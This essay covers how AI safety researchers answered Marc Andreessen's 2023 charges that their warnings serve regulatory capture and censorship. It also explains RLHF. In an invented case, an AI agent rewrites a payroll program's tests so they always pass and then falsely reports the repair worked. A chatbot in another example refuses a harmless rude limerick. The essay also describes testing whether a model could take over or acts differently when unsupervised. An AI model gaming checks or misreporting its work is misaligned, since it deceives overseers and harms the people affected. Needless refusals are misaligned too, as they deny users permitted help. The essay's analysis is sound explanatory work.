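# How AI safety researchers answered the 2023 charges of censorship and regulatory capture

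## The 2023 investor essays and the charges they made

In 2023 the American investor Marc Andreessen published two essays defending artificial intelligence (AI) against its critics. He argued that people who warned of an AI catastrophe were, intentionally or not, helping governments to control speech and a few large companies to shut out competitors. AI safety researchers, who had given many of those warnings, replied that he had misdescribed their work and its likely effects.

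Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm had a financial stake in the argument. TIME reported that it backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. The first essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", appeared on June 6, 2023 and was about 7,000 words long. Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed on October 16.

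Following the dispute requires a few definitions. Alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. Many people who work on it fear catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether through someone's misuse of a system or the system's own actions. Content moderation is separate work, in which a company decides what speech or output its platform or model will allow; companies often call it "trust and safety". An incumbent is a company already established in a market, here a leading AI developer such as OpenAI or Google. Licensing would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for it in May 2023. The libertarian magazine Reason quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, comparing the idea to a driving test: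 "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license."

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry bends rules or regulators to its own benefit and against the public's. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for it: the policy must harm the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it. A good rule is therefore not capture just because a company wanted it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes in its definition that capture does not require bribery or bad faith. In the classic model, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, incumbents support strict rules such as licensing to block newcomers. Economists now also count the opposite case, where companies lobby to weaken or prevent rules. Andreessen uses the classic sense throughout, so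 he does not address capture by companies that want no rules.

### The capture argument

In his June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) discusses five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth, but answers that existing law already forbids those bad things and that governments should use AI for defense. Before discussing these fears, he makes an argument about what happens to reform movements in general, which safety researchers found the hardest part to answer.

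He borrowed its outline from the economist Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when he published the theory in 1983. *Bootleggers and Baptists* gives the example of a law that shuts bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists want the law for moral reasons, and bootleggers want it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. "Both parties gain", Yandle wrote, and the regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

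Andreessen moved the story to the national Prohibition of the 1920s and changed its ending. In his version, a new technology frightens people, and sincere reformers, the Baptists, demand restrictions to prevent a disaster. For AI, the Baptists are the believers in existential risk, and he grants that "they really mean it". The bootleggers are people who notice that restrictions would keep competitors out. For AI, he identifies them as chief executives who would make more money inside "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and from open source (his term for what others call open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). The Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical operators, so when the government writes the rules, the bootleggers get what they want and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong.

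His evidence is a single case, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He says reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law Congress passed in the reformers' name and are now much larger. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, thought experts would quibble with the particulars but that many shared Andreessen's broad view of the law. Still, the law didn't necessarily cause the banks' growth after 2010, and Andreessen doesn't estimate how large they would have become without it.

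Andreessen's argument depends little on anyone's motives. He writes that reformers serve as cover "even when the Baptists are genuine – and even when the Baptists are right". An alignment researcher therefore could not answer it by showing that she has no financial stake, that she is sincere, or even that she is right about the danger.

The June essay does not explain how rules come to favor the big firms. Andreessen gave part of an explanation on a podcast that July, as Confino reported. He said large companies want a regime in which nobody can enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" and a long list of compliance checks. A spokesperson for a16z declined to name the companies he meant. Others have since added to the explanation. R Street, a free-market think tank, calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and accuses none of them of seeking capture.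 It argues that compliance costs burden small firms most, and that lawmakers who do not understand a complex technology must rely on the industry for advice about it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes large technology firms that promote their own internal practices as the responsible standard, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to meet it. Together, these accounts make a stronger case than Andreessen's essay did, and none of them requires a conspiracy.

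The argument is weak in its last step, which infers that the Baptists lose because the bootleggers profit. Yandle did not claim this in 1983, and his later examples support it only some of the time. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he described how federal limits on logging, meant to save the northern spotted owl, closed more than five million acres of public forest in the Pacific Northwest. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had its own forests, earned 81 percent more in one quarter than a year earlier, but the environmentalists still got the owl habitat they wanted. The Clean Air Act of 1977 served environmentalists less well. It required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal, and so protected the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states. Yandle thought that in some cases lovers of clean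 air had no cause to celebrate. The two cases differ in the details of the rules, which Yandle says are what bootleggers usually care about.

So a rule can enrich incumbents and still do what reformers wanted. If the danger is as large as safety researchers believe, they might reasonably accept that. Andreessen would not, because he thinks the danger is imaginary. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people "a profound category error", since AI is mathematics and code and has no goals. He also complains that people who believe in the danger offer no testable hypothesis. When asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World* what would change his mind, he offered an AI that builds its own chip plants or hires a hitman to kill him. Such evidence would come too late to be much use as a warning. His case against AI rules rests partly on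 the capture argument and partly on this much more contestable view of the risk, and a reader can accept the first without the second.

Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, gave a similar warning about regulatory capture that September, as Fortune (2023) reported. Altman had assured lawmakers in May that he did not want to slow down smaller startups or open-source efforts. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies' self-serving accusations of capture, and they cite Andreessen among their examples. The doubt is fair, given what a16z invests in. But his argument doesn't depend on the researchers acting in bad faith, and his own self-interest doesn't refute it, so it still needs an answer.

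Andreessen also attacked his opponents' motives. Early in the essay he writes that "a cynic would suggest" that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because their universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. The charge is broad, and the passage links to Stanford's AI institute, the Brookings Institution and a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A few pages later he makes the charge in his own voice, writing of AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers that "they are paid to be doomers". People whose jobs depend on a danger do have a reason not to conclude that it is small. That is a reason to check their work, but it is not evidence that the work is wrong. The charge also fits badly with his other explanation, a page later, that AI risk is an apocalypse cult whose members have whipped themselves into a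 frenzy, since cult members would believe in the danger without being paid.

### The censorship argument

Andreessen makes his argument about speech when discussing the fear that AI will ruin society. He writes that he had "a front row seat" for the fights over content moderation on social media, and he was still on the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company, when he wrote the essay. He first concedes that any service that carries or generates speech will have some restrictions, since no country allows all speech and nearly every society bans child pornography and incitement to violence.

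He argues that once a company has a framework for removing even the worst material, government agencies, pressure groups and nongovernmental organizations make their own demands, each going further than the last. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", he writes. To support this, he links to the Twitter Files, internal documents about moderation that the platform's new owner had released to journalists, and to a letter about a subpoena from Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee. He says the people who made these demands of social media have now brought the same concerns about hate speech, algorithmic bias and misinformation to AI, under the name "AI alignment". He considers the stakes higher this time because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". A rule about what an AI may say could affect schoolwork, medicine, search and office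 work all at once, not just what people post on a social network.

Marc Andreessen overstates his case when he calls the slide from some speech restrictions to more an "inevitability." If every platform starts with some restrictions, every platform should end up with more, yet he allows for "certain exceptions" to the trend in social media. The milder claim, that limits on speech tend to attract demands for more limits, is consistent with those exceptions and much harder to dismiss.

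The larger difficulty is that Andreessen, in charging alignment researchers with speech control, applies the word "alignment" to the wrong group. He writes that the field's name had recently changed from "AI safety", used by people who feared that AI would kill everyone, to "AI alignment", used by people worried about harmful output. But alignment was the name that researchers worried about catastrophe gave their own technical problem, and a researcher who works on it may have no opinion about hate speech. Andreessen knew that the two groups did not get along. In the same paragraph, he reports that "the original AI safety people are frustrated by this shift" and that some had proposed calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism" to keep it separate.

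The censorship charge should not be dismissed on a point of vocabulary. A method that gets a model to do what its designers want can also make it refuse to say what they don't want said, whatever the method's inventors intended. Andreessen also made a version of the charge that does not depend on the word. On the July podcast, he called bans on open-source AI an attack on free speech, because they would mean telling people that "they can't write code and put it on the internet". Such a ban would restrict what people may publish even if its supporters cared only about preventing catastrophe.

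### The October manifesto

The second essay, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), contains little new argument about AI but adds a moral accusation and a longer list of opponents. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths a delayed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". This puts the burden of justification on whoever asks for caution. He also described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, in which he included "existential risk" alongside "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". His June essay had discussed killer AI and harmful output under separate headings, but in October he put both concerns on one list. He counts regulatory capture and speech control among the enemies, which he describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) called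 the manifesto the boldest denunciation of technology regulation Silicon Valley had heard in years and noted that the Senate majority leader listened to Andreessen.

### Four charges and a test for the replies

The essays contain four separate charges, and an answer to one is often no answer to the next. Two of them make up the capture charge:

1. Safety researchers earn their living by raising the alarm, so the public should discount what they say.
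2. Sincere warnings serve incumbents, which use them to obtain rules that keep competitors out.

The other two make up the censorship charge:

3. Alignment is speech control under a technical name.
4. Limits on what AI may say will expand without end once they exist.

A reply to any of these charges succeeded if it meets three conditions. First, it has to answer the charge as Andreessen made it. A researcher who defends her sincerity, for example, addresses the charge about pay but not the charge that warnings serve incumbents. Second, later events have to support the reply. If researchers said that their proposals would spare startups, the laws that followed should have spared startups. If they said that safety rules would leave speech alone, that can be checked against what companies and governments later did. Third, opponents or governments should have responded by dropping a claim, changing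 a bill or adopting the researchers' distinction. This third condition provides the weakest evidence, since politicians change course for many reasons, and a reply that meets only the first two may have been correct but failed to persuade anyone.

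## December 2022 to spring 2023: separating catastrophic risk from content moderation

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT and six months before Andreessen published his first essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. He worried that the public would confuse alignment with making chatbots inoffensive. Christiano had helped develop the training method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT and, according to Filan (2021), had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on aligning future systems.

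Christiano defined alignment technically, without mentioning offensive speech. He cared about the problem chiefly because he thought that, without alignment, AI was reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at "around 10–20%, which is high enough to obsess over". He gave no argument for the figure, and when a commenter asked for one, he pointed to essays that made the case at length. But his distinction between preventing extinction and preventing rude answers doesn't depend on the figure, and even a reader who puts the risk at zero can accept it.

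He counted some chatbot failures as misalignment. ChatGPT made up facts and often defended them when a user objected, and AI systems often said offensive things, neither of which their designers wanted. He thought such failures gave researchers something to practice on. But he feared that if companies held up "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" as the great successes of alignment, people who found those systems irritating might turn against alignment itself, and that could undermine the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

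One commenter thought the backlash had begun. Stability AI had delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it on data without sexual images. Users were angry, and the new version seemed worse at drawing people. The commenter knew of someone who had responded by buying a machine with four high-end chips to train their own version. Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, so its users could do this, while ChatGPT's users could not.

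Christiano thought that solving alignment would not settle the arguments over content. Developers would decide whether their systems wrote sexual material or gave opinions on current politics, customers would choose among those systems, and legislators would set limits. He had views on those questions but did not think it was an alignment researcher's business to press them. He wanted to campaign only for developers not to deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and he said he would help states intervene if necessary. He was therefore taking a position on regulation, but in his post he did not answer the charge that incumbents would exploit whatever rules followed.

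### How training from human feedback works

The confusion had a technical basis, because companies used one method for both purposes. David Krueger, a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* what GPT-3, ChatGPT's precursor, was like without it. GPT-3 could only continue a text. Given a list that paired "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and ended at "Apple", it would probably supply "Pomme", so it could translate, but it did not follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned it into a product that people could use without such tricks. The main one was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually has three steps:

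1. People write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and raters, following the company's guidelines, say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answer A scores $d$ points more than answer B, the standard formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at $1/(1+e^{-d})$. A lead of two points means about 88 percent.
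3. The first model answers many more requests, and an algorithm adjusts it so that its answers earn higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the model they had after the first step, because otherwise it tends to drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates.

The mathematics is the same whatever the raters prefer. Guidelines can tell them to favor admissions of uncertainty, which makes a chatbot more honest, or to penalize crude jokes, which makes it prim. A researcher worried about extinction could therefore study honesty with the same tool that a trust and safety team used to avoid embarrassing headlines. A commenter under Christiano's post wanted OpenAI to state prominently that ChatGPT reflected "openai's selection of raters", so that annoyed users would blame the company rather than the idea of steering a model. Another asked whether alignment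 had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". The reply, which gave no figures, was that honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness even in the work on ChatGPT.

### A refused joke and a faked test

Two invented cases illustrate the difference in aims. In the first, a man asks a chatbot for a rude limerick about his brother to read at a birthday party, and the chatbot declines and offers a kind one. In the second, a company asks an AI agent, a system that can run commands on a computer, to repair its payroll program. The agent cannot find the fault, so it rewrites the program's tests so that they always pass, then reports that the repair worked. The second case was already plausible in the spring of 2023. Christiano said in the comments that people commonly used GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, as an agent, and he expected that programmers would soon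 give it whole problems to investigate.

The refusal may not be an alignment failure. If the company told its raters to mark down insults, the chatbot is doing what the company wants, and the man disagrees with the company. If the company meant to permit friendly teasing and training made the chatbot too cautious, it is slightly misaligned. The agent was clearly misaligned, because its developer and its customer both wanted a working program. Training had rewarded it for passing tests, and rewriting the tests was the easiest way to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking.

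The man loses a joke, and he knows it. Refusals could do more damage if every popular chatbot declined to make the same political arguments, which is closer to what Andreessen feared. Because of the faked tests, employees who have never heard of the agent receive the wrong pay, and nobody notices until they complain. If a far more capable agent deceived the people checking its work while controlling something more dangerous than a payroll, the result could be the kind of catastrophe that alignment researchers want to prevent.

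Outsiders can test a chatbot for excessive refusal as well as the company can, by sending it several hundred rude but harmless requests and counting how many it declines. Christiano noted that companies' decisions about content attract so much scrutiny partly because "anyone can run the model a bunch of times". Counting passed tests would not expose the agent, because it faked the passes. An examiner needs extra tests that the agent cannot see or edit, a record of the commands it ran, and a way to check whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unsupervised.

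When a commenter asked how he would judge whether GPT-4 posed a significant risk of killing everyone, Christiano said he would first test whether it could take over if it tried, as ARC was starting to do. If a model might be capable of that, and its training might plausibly lead it to try, he would ask the developer to produce evidence that it wouldn't. He would measure, among other things, whether the model ever made "abrupt shifts to novel reward-hacking behaviors". His plan had nothing to do with offensive language. He thought GPT-4 was safe mainly because it was not capable enough.

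The remedies also differ. A company can fix the refusal by rewriting its guidelines and retraining the model, and meanwhile the man can try a competitor's chatbot. Rewriting the guidelines would do little to stop the agent from cheating, because nobody had told it that cheating was acceptable. Its developers could lock the test files and reward it for admitting failure. But if they penalize only the cheating they catch, they may train it to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Switching to a competitor might not help, since an agent trained the same way could have the same fault.

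### Casper's case for an alliance

Stephen Casper, then at MIT, did not want a sharp separation. He called his response to Christiano, *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, "a reply but not an objection". Casper agreed that inoffensive chatbots might cause a backlash, but he disagreed with treating work on extinction as unconnected with work on AI's present uses. He included self-driving cars, recommender systems, weapons and unemployment in the latter, as well as bias and the misuse of image generators.

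He gave three reasons for working on these uses. First, harms short of extinction matter in themselves. Second, the work yields methods that researchers can reuse, such as ways for a self-driving car to detect unfamiliar situations or for a recommender system to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want. Third, a field with many critics needs allies, and people trying to make AI go better in different ways have opponents in common.

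Casper extended the point about reuse to law. Dealing with discriminatory AI or the misuse of image generators would require legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to seek redress. He thought that "lots of laws and bureaucracy" of this kind might also create "filters and obstacles to the deployment of risky systems". He added, "If auditing and slow timelines are good, so is this kind of bureaucracy."

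Andreessen's slippery slope argument rests on a similar prediction. He and Casper both expected rules to expand beyond the purpose governments first adopted them for, and Casper hoped they would. But Andreessen expected ever more restrictions on speech, while Casper expected obstacles to dangerous systems and did not ask for wider limits on what people or chatbots could say.

Still, an investor could fairly quote the remark against the safety researchers. A legislator who votes for a rule against biased hiring software has not voted to slow down AI, and voters who approve of the rule may not approve of the delay. The extra bureaucracy would also burden developers whose systems endanger nobody, including the startups that Andreessen wanted to protect. But reusing an auditor's skills for a more serious danger isn't sinister in itself, and the remark was one researcher thinking aloud on a forum,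 in a sentence that began with "if". It is evidence that the idea had some appeal among safety researchers, but not that they planned to carry it out.

Casper also thought Christiano was watching for the wrong backlash. He called it "empirically, overwhelmingly clear" that the greater danger came from the safety community's failure to engage with people working on nearer-term problems, several of whom had told him they felt dismissed. He had a point about the hostility from that side, but Andreessen's essays soon showed that the other backlash was serious too. Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, imagines future historians trying to understand how safety researchers wanted to be friends with both the AI ethics camp and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, while each camp thought they belonged to the other.

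One commenter under Casper's post argued that the people worth influencing were the technophiles building AI, who regarded most near-term safety people as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". The commenter thought researchers worried about extinction could earn the builders' trust by making clear that they did not support "the bad behaviour of many AI bias people", and that the simplest way to start was to put less effort into good relations with the near-term camp. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that researchers should say which work they agree with and which they don't, and that people in research labs often find it "vaguely dishonest or overly political" to join or shun a camp. A deep learning researcher who had come to believe in AI safety wrote that the AI safety community could seem cliquey and dismissive, which discouraged others from joining.

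These commenters' argument for distance is weaker than Christiano's. He separated two problems because they were different, whereas they wanted to separate two groups of people because engineers disliked one of them. A sceptic could dismiss that as public relations. But their comments are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that alignment was the speech-control movement under a new name, since some of the people he was accusing disliked that movement about as much as he did.

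### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Researchers also tried to solve the problem with a new name, "AI notkilleveryoneism". Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the movement. Landau-Taylor, a critic of that movement, says its members first called their subject "AI safety", but people with smaller concerns took over that phrase and then its replacement, "AI alignment". Yudkowsky then wanted a name that nobody could take over, and few people worried about hate speech would say their work was to prevent everyone's death.

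Krueger puts more of the responsibility on the researchers themselves. He says they adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to make their fears respectable, by grouping them with ordinary problems such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. The tactic worked, but it made the phrase less precise. "Alignment" was more specific, and he noted in his 2021 doctoral thesis that it had become the more popular term. Then language models made alignment commercially useful, and Krueger says AI researchers began to use the word for getting such models to do what people wanted. His explanation is more convincing than a takeover by outsiders because it accounts for the loss of both names without assuming that anyone stole them.

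Others shared Yudkowsky's dissatisfaction with the old labels. In October 2022 Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, was willing to give up the label "AI safety" if it misled people. He wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that he saw the danger as part of a larger project, to "cause AI to produce optimal long-term outcomes". By March 2023 the new term had reached MIRI's blog, in a post about a neglected "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" (MIRI, 2023), with the old word in parentheses evidently to help readers understand the new one.

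The term never replaced the names it was meant to, and Landau-Taylor judged that it "unsurprisingly" failed to catch on among the people it described. It survives mostly in jokes. Most of the collection in the *AI Safety Memes Wiki* comes from an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes. Andreessen knew the term but still did not use "alignment" as the researchers did.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers the public regards as experts and includes in political discussion. For example, a legislator who asks for advice on "AI safety" might hear from a specialist in biased hiring software or from someone who studies how AI could escape human control, and the two might recommend very different laws.

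### Where the distinction is weak

Christiano's distinction is a good answer to the charge that alignment is speech control under a technical name, if the charge is about what alignment researchers are trying to do. They would worry about an agent that fakes its test results whatever they thought about offensive text. Christiano also drew the distinction before Andreessen made the charge, so he could not have invented it as an excuse.

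This distinction is less satisfactory as an answer about effects. As Christiano defines it, alignment gives designers more control over their systems, which they can use to restrict speech. One commenter suggested that if only a few large developers survived, they might collude by "indoctrinating their AIs with the same ideology", and that governments might even encourage them. Andreessen later voiced a similar fear, that AI would become a control layer for everything. Christiano replied to the commenter that he thought such collusion would be illegal if it served the company's preferences and not its customers', and that it would make the company a political target. The legal claim is doubtful, since he cited no law and American companies are generally free to publish material with a political slant.

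Christiano's better reply was that developers already had cruder ways to change what a model said, so giving up alignment research would not take that power away from them. He wrote that people who disliked how AI empowered their political opponents should resist AI development itself "rather than hoping that no one can control AI". This is a good reason to continue the research, but in giving it he concedes that the research helps whoever wants to control a chatbot's speech. On whether restrictions would keep growing, he said only that people overstated the current "censorship" and were too pessimistic about its future. He gave no evidence for this, so it does little to answer the slippery slope argument.

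Researchers and projects overlapped as well. A commenter under Casper's post cited Redwood Research, an organization concerned with catastrophic risk, which had worked on preventing a language model from describing physical harm. Academics had long studied the same problem as part of ordinary safe language generation. Krueger recalls that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first alignment and safety work on language models, and he thinks this later made it easier for opponents to dismiss all of AI safety as "wokeness". Andreessen was wrong about where the word "alignment" came from, but someone who looked only at how alignment techniques were used on chatbots in early 2023 could easily have made the same mistake.

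Misuse is harder still to fit into the distinction. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, the company has limited what its model may say to prevent mass deaths, probably with the same training that blocked the limerick. The refusal is both content moderation and catastrophic-risk work. Christiano's post does not resolve such cases, because it is mainly about systems that act against their designers' wishes, and here the danger comes from a system that does what its user asks. A safety researcher who supports the refusal has to defend a limit on speech and explain what would keep it narrow. The same difficulty returned when governments later tried to separate security testing from speech.

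## June and July 2023: the first replies to "Why AI Will Save the World"

Few alignment researchers directly answered Andreessen's June essay. Most early replies came from a podcaster, a newsletter writer, a handful of investors and people on internet forums, and focused mainly on whether AI could kill everyone. Journalists also noticed the speech charge. Gordon's (2023) news report the day after the essay, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, began with Andreessen's complaint that the "thought police" were holding AI back.

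### Patel's rebuttal

Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen on his podcast earlier that year, published a point-by-point rebuttal within ten days. He complained that Andreessen had confused worries about alignment with the concerns of "trust and safety" staff. Christiano had drawn the same distinction the previous December, and it answers the charge that alignment is speech control under a technical name. Patel also agreed with much of the essay. He thought that regulation often backfires, that people overstate the risks of misinformation and inequality, and that it would be bad for China to overtake the United States in AI. These concessions strengthened his answer to the speech charge, since someone who thinks the risks of misinformation are overstated is unlikely to be using extinction as a pretext for rules against it.

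Patel disagreed mainly about the danger. Andreessen had described AI as a technology that people own and control, and that is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Patel replied that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down either. He also cited the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a weaker example because nobody has shown that the Covid pandemic began there. One reader objected that operator error caused the Chernobyl disaster, but that helps Patel's argument that people can own and run a machine and still lose control of it.

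Another reader made the better objection that nuclear bombs exist and viruses demonstrably spread out of control, whereas nobody had shown that a statistical model could develop a mind of its own. The law, this reader wrote, should not rest on "fictional what ifs". Patel's examples do show that ownership and good intentions don't guarantee safety, but an analogy can't establish whether AI can get out of control, which needs separate evidence.

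Patel also called AI "potentially more powerful than any human". A reader protested that Andreessen had only said AI would augment human intelligence, and someone else replied that this power followed from everything Andreessen expected AI to do. Andreessen's argument about speech supports that reply. He feared speech rules for AI because he expected it to become the control layer for everything. If it does, a fault in the AI itself would do damage everywhere at once. Alignment researchers study such faults, which need not involve a plot to kill anyone. Andreessen can't easily argue that AI is powerful enough to make censorship frightening but too weak to be dangerous in any other way.

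Patel argued that if China developed AI first, much of the harm would come from its probably giving no thought to alignment. One reader disagreed, writing that the Chinese government had more reason than anyone to solve alignment, because it wanted AI that would enforce its political agenda, and "that's alignment". The remark is awkward for people who want to keep alignment and censorship separate, because it describes a government that would want alignment in order to censor.

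In July, Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* that Andreessen found officials' attitudes changed once China came up. By his account, then, one of the points Patel had granted swayed policymakers.

Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, had expected this because Andreessen often blocked people over a single tweet. In *AI #16* (2023), Mowshowitz wrote that some of the responses in Patel's rebuttal failed and that Patel had overlooked some obvious ones, but that the best showed how badly Andreessen's claims contradicted each other.

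### Arguments about motives

Several people objected more to how Andreessen explained his opponents' views than to his optimism. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer, gave the journalist Matthew Yglesias a word for this, "Bulverism", which C. S. Lewis coined for answering an argument by speculating about why someone makes it. Sherjil Ozair, an AI researcher, called the essay "Cargo Cult Optimism". Mowshowitz collected both remarks in *AI #15* (2023), published two days after the essay.

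An investor made the same complaint in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, published by the European venture capital firm Point Nine. The writer loved Andreessen for "inventing the browser" and would have welcomed a good counterargument, but found the essay "riddled with ad hominem arguments". The writer claimed that Andreessen said only one thing about the danger itself, that AI has no goals because it is not alive. That isn't quite fair, since Andreessen also complained that believers in the danger offered no testable hypothesis, though he wrote far more about the believers than about the hypothesis.

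Another investor, who worked in private equity and admitted to being no AI expert, replied on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss much of their work. The investor was "MASSIVELY bullish on AI" and thought it might one day let people live almost indefinitely, but *Why AI may not save the world* still criticized Andreessen's treatment of the risks as superficial. Neither investor fits his description of people "paid to be doomers", and if anything, their jobs gave them a reason to agree with him. However, they could not answer that charge on behalf of researchers who were paid to work on AI risk.

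*AI #15* reports a defense by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Janus vouched that the roughly 300 people then working on existential risk from AI were sincere and would all rather be doing something else, such as making big money in technology or finance. This is only one person's word, but it is relevant because people who could earn more elsewhere are probably not raising the alarm for the salary. The defense is weaker for employees of the leading AI companies, some of whom said they feared extinction from the systems they were building. When Mowshowitz added to a list of possible reasons for this, he included "I wanted the money".

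*Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World* asked for help on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often give money or time to AI safety. The poster was worried about the essay's reach, as Andreessen had 1.2 million Twitter followers, and hoped to interview or debate him. Andreessen had compared AI risk to millennialism, the belief in a coming end of the world. The post criticized his analysis of millennialism as poor and complained of "underhanded insults" in the essay. It also rejected his inference that an AI without intentions can't be a threat, but did not mention regulatory capture.

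One reader of Patel's rebuttal defended Andreessen's insults. The reader wrote that nobody can argue with a cult, so Andreessen could only publicly call it one and hope that people drifted away. Someone replied that even if everyone who fears AI belongs to a cult, Andreessen still has to show that AI won't kill us. That reply is correct, and it also answers the charge about pay. But some of Andreessen's critics made personal attacks too. A commenter who claimed to do technical work in AI safety called him "literally laughable" and advised against engaging with him on anything except investing. Another suspected that he had written the essay to promote his portfolio.

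### "The Dial of Progress"

Mowshowitz had drafted a detailed rebuttal and deleted it. He doubted he could finish it without ranting, and he saw little point in offering counterarguments to someone who he thought didn't believe his own arguments. The following week he published "The Dial of Progress", a theory of why two people he respected, Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, had argued so badly. Cowen had criticized a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI that many leading AI scientists had signed.

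According to the theory, a society has a single dial for all progress. Turning it up lets people build houses, power plants or software without asking permission, while turning it down means they need approval from officials and neighbors. Every public statement about a technology nudges the dial up or down, because a message like "build more of everything, except one dangerous kind of AI" is too complicated for public debate.

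A researcher who warns about extinction therefore pushes society slightly toward requiring permission for everything, rather than toward a narrow rule against extinction. Housing and energy suffer, and the new rules for AI favor insiders and hamper useful products without guarding against the danger. Someone who believes this and wants progress should praise AI in public whether or not each particular claim is true. Any work on preventing extinction should go on quietly, among company staff and officials who can follow the details.

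Mowshowitz guessed that Andreessen and Cowen held this belief, and he had some evidence for Cowen. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson had proposed letting small groups choose to catch Covid under controlled conditions, in isolation. Cowen replied that politics would turn this into letting the virus run wild, since "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". For Andreessen, Mowshowitz offered only the poor quality of the essay as evidence.

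Mowshowitz hardly needed to guess, because Andreessen had already published half of the theory. The Baptists and bootleggers argument also holds that a true warning, once it reaches the government, leads to rules that benefit insiders. Mowshowitz treated this as a hidden motive and so missed the chance to answer it as an argument. He also explained an opponent's views by speculating about motives, much as Andreessen had done, though far more kindly.

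Mowshowitz accepted a good deal of the theory. He thought the dial "somewhat exists", and if someone gave him control of it, he would turn it up as high as it would go, AI included, even though he believed AI might kill everyone. He thought a prosperous society with a future to look forward to would make better decisions about AI, and he would take that gamble. He would have much preferred two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else.

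He did not accept that the dial excused bad arguments. He pointed out that people slowly became more sensible about masks, surfaces and the outdoors during the pandemic, even though the public argued mostly about whether to do more or less. He credited people who kept saying they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the dumb one. If nobody does that, politicians have no reason to choose the sensible version.

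He then proposed some trades to Andreessen's side:

- Both sides would drop the slogans and discuss in earnest how far the single-dial theory is true and what would improve humanity's chances.
- Safety advocates would concentrate on private work with AI companies and officials, and the enthusiasts would support that work in private.
- Safety advocates would ask for more safety research instead of a slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had suggested spending as much effort on safety as on basic capabilities. Mowshowitz noted that this far exceeded the share even at Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had left OpenAI and made safety their stated purpose.
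- Safety advocates would campaign for progress in housing, energy, immigration and medicine. The enthusiasts would turn their attention to the same subjects and, when asked about extinction, politely decline to comment.

The proposal for private work would have made capture easier, a drawback that Mowshowitz did not discuss. Startups have much less chance to object to an understanding that a few officials and large companies reach in private than to a bill they can read about.

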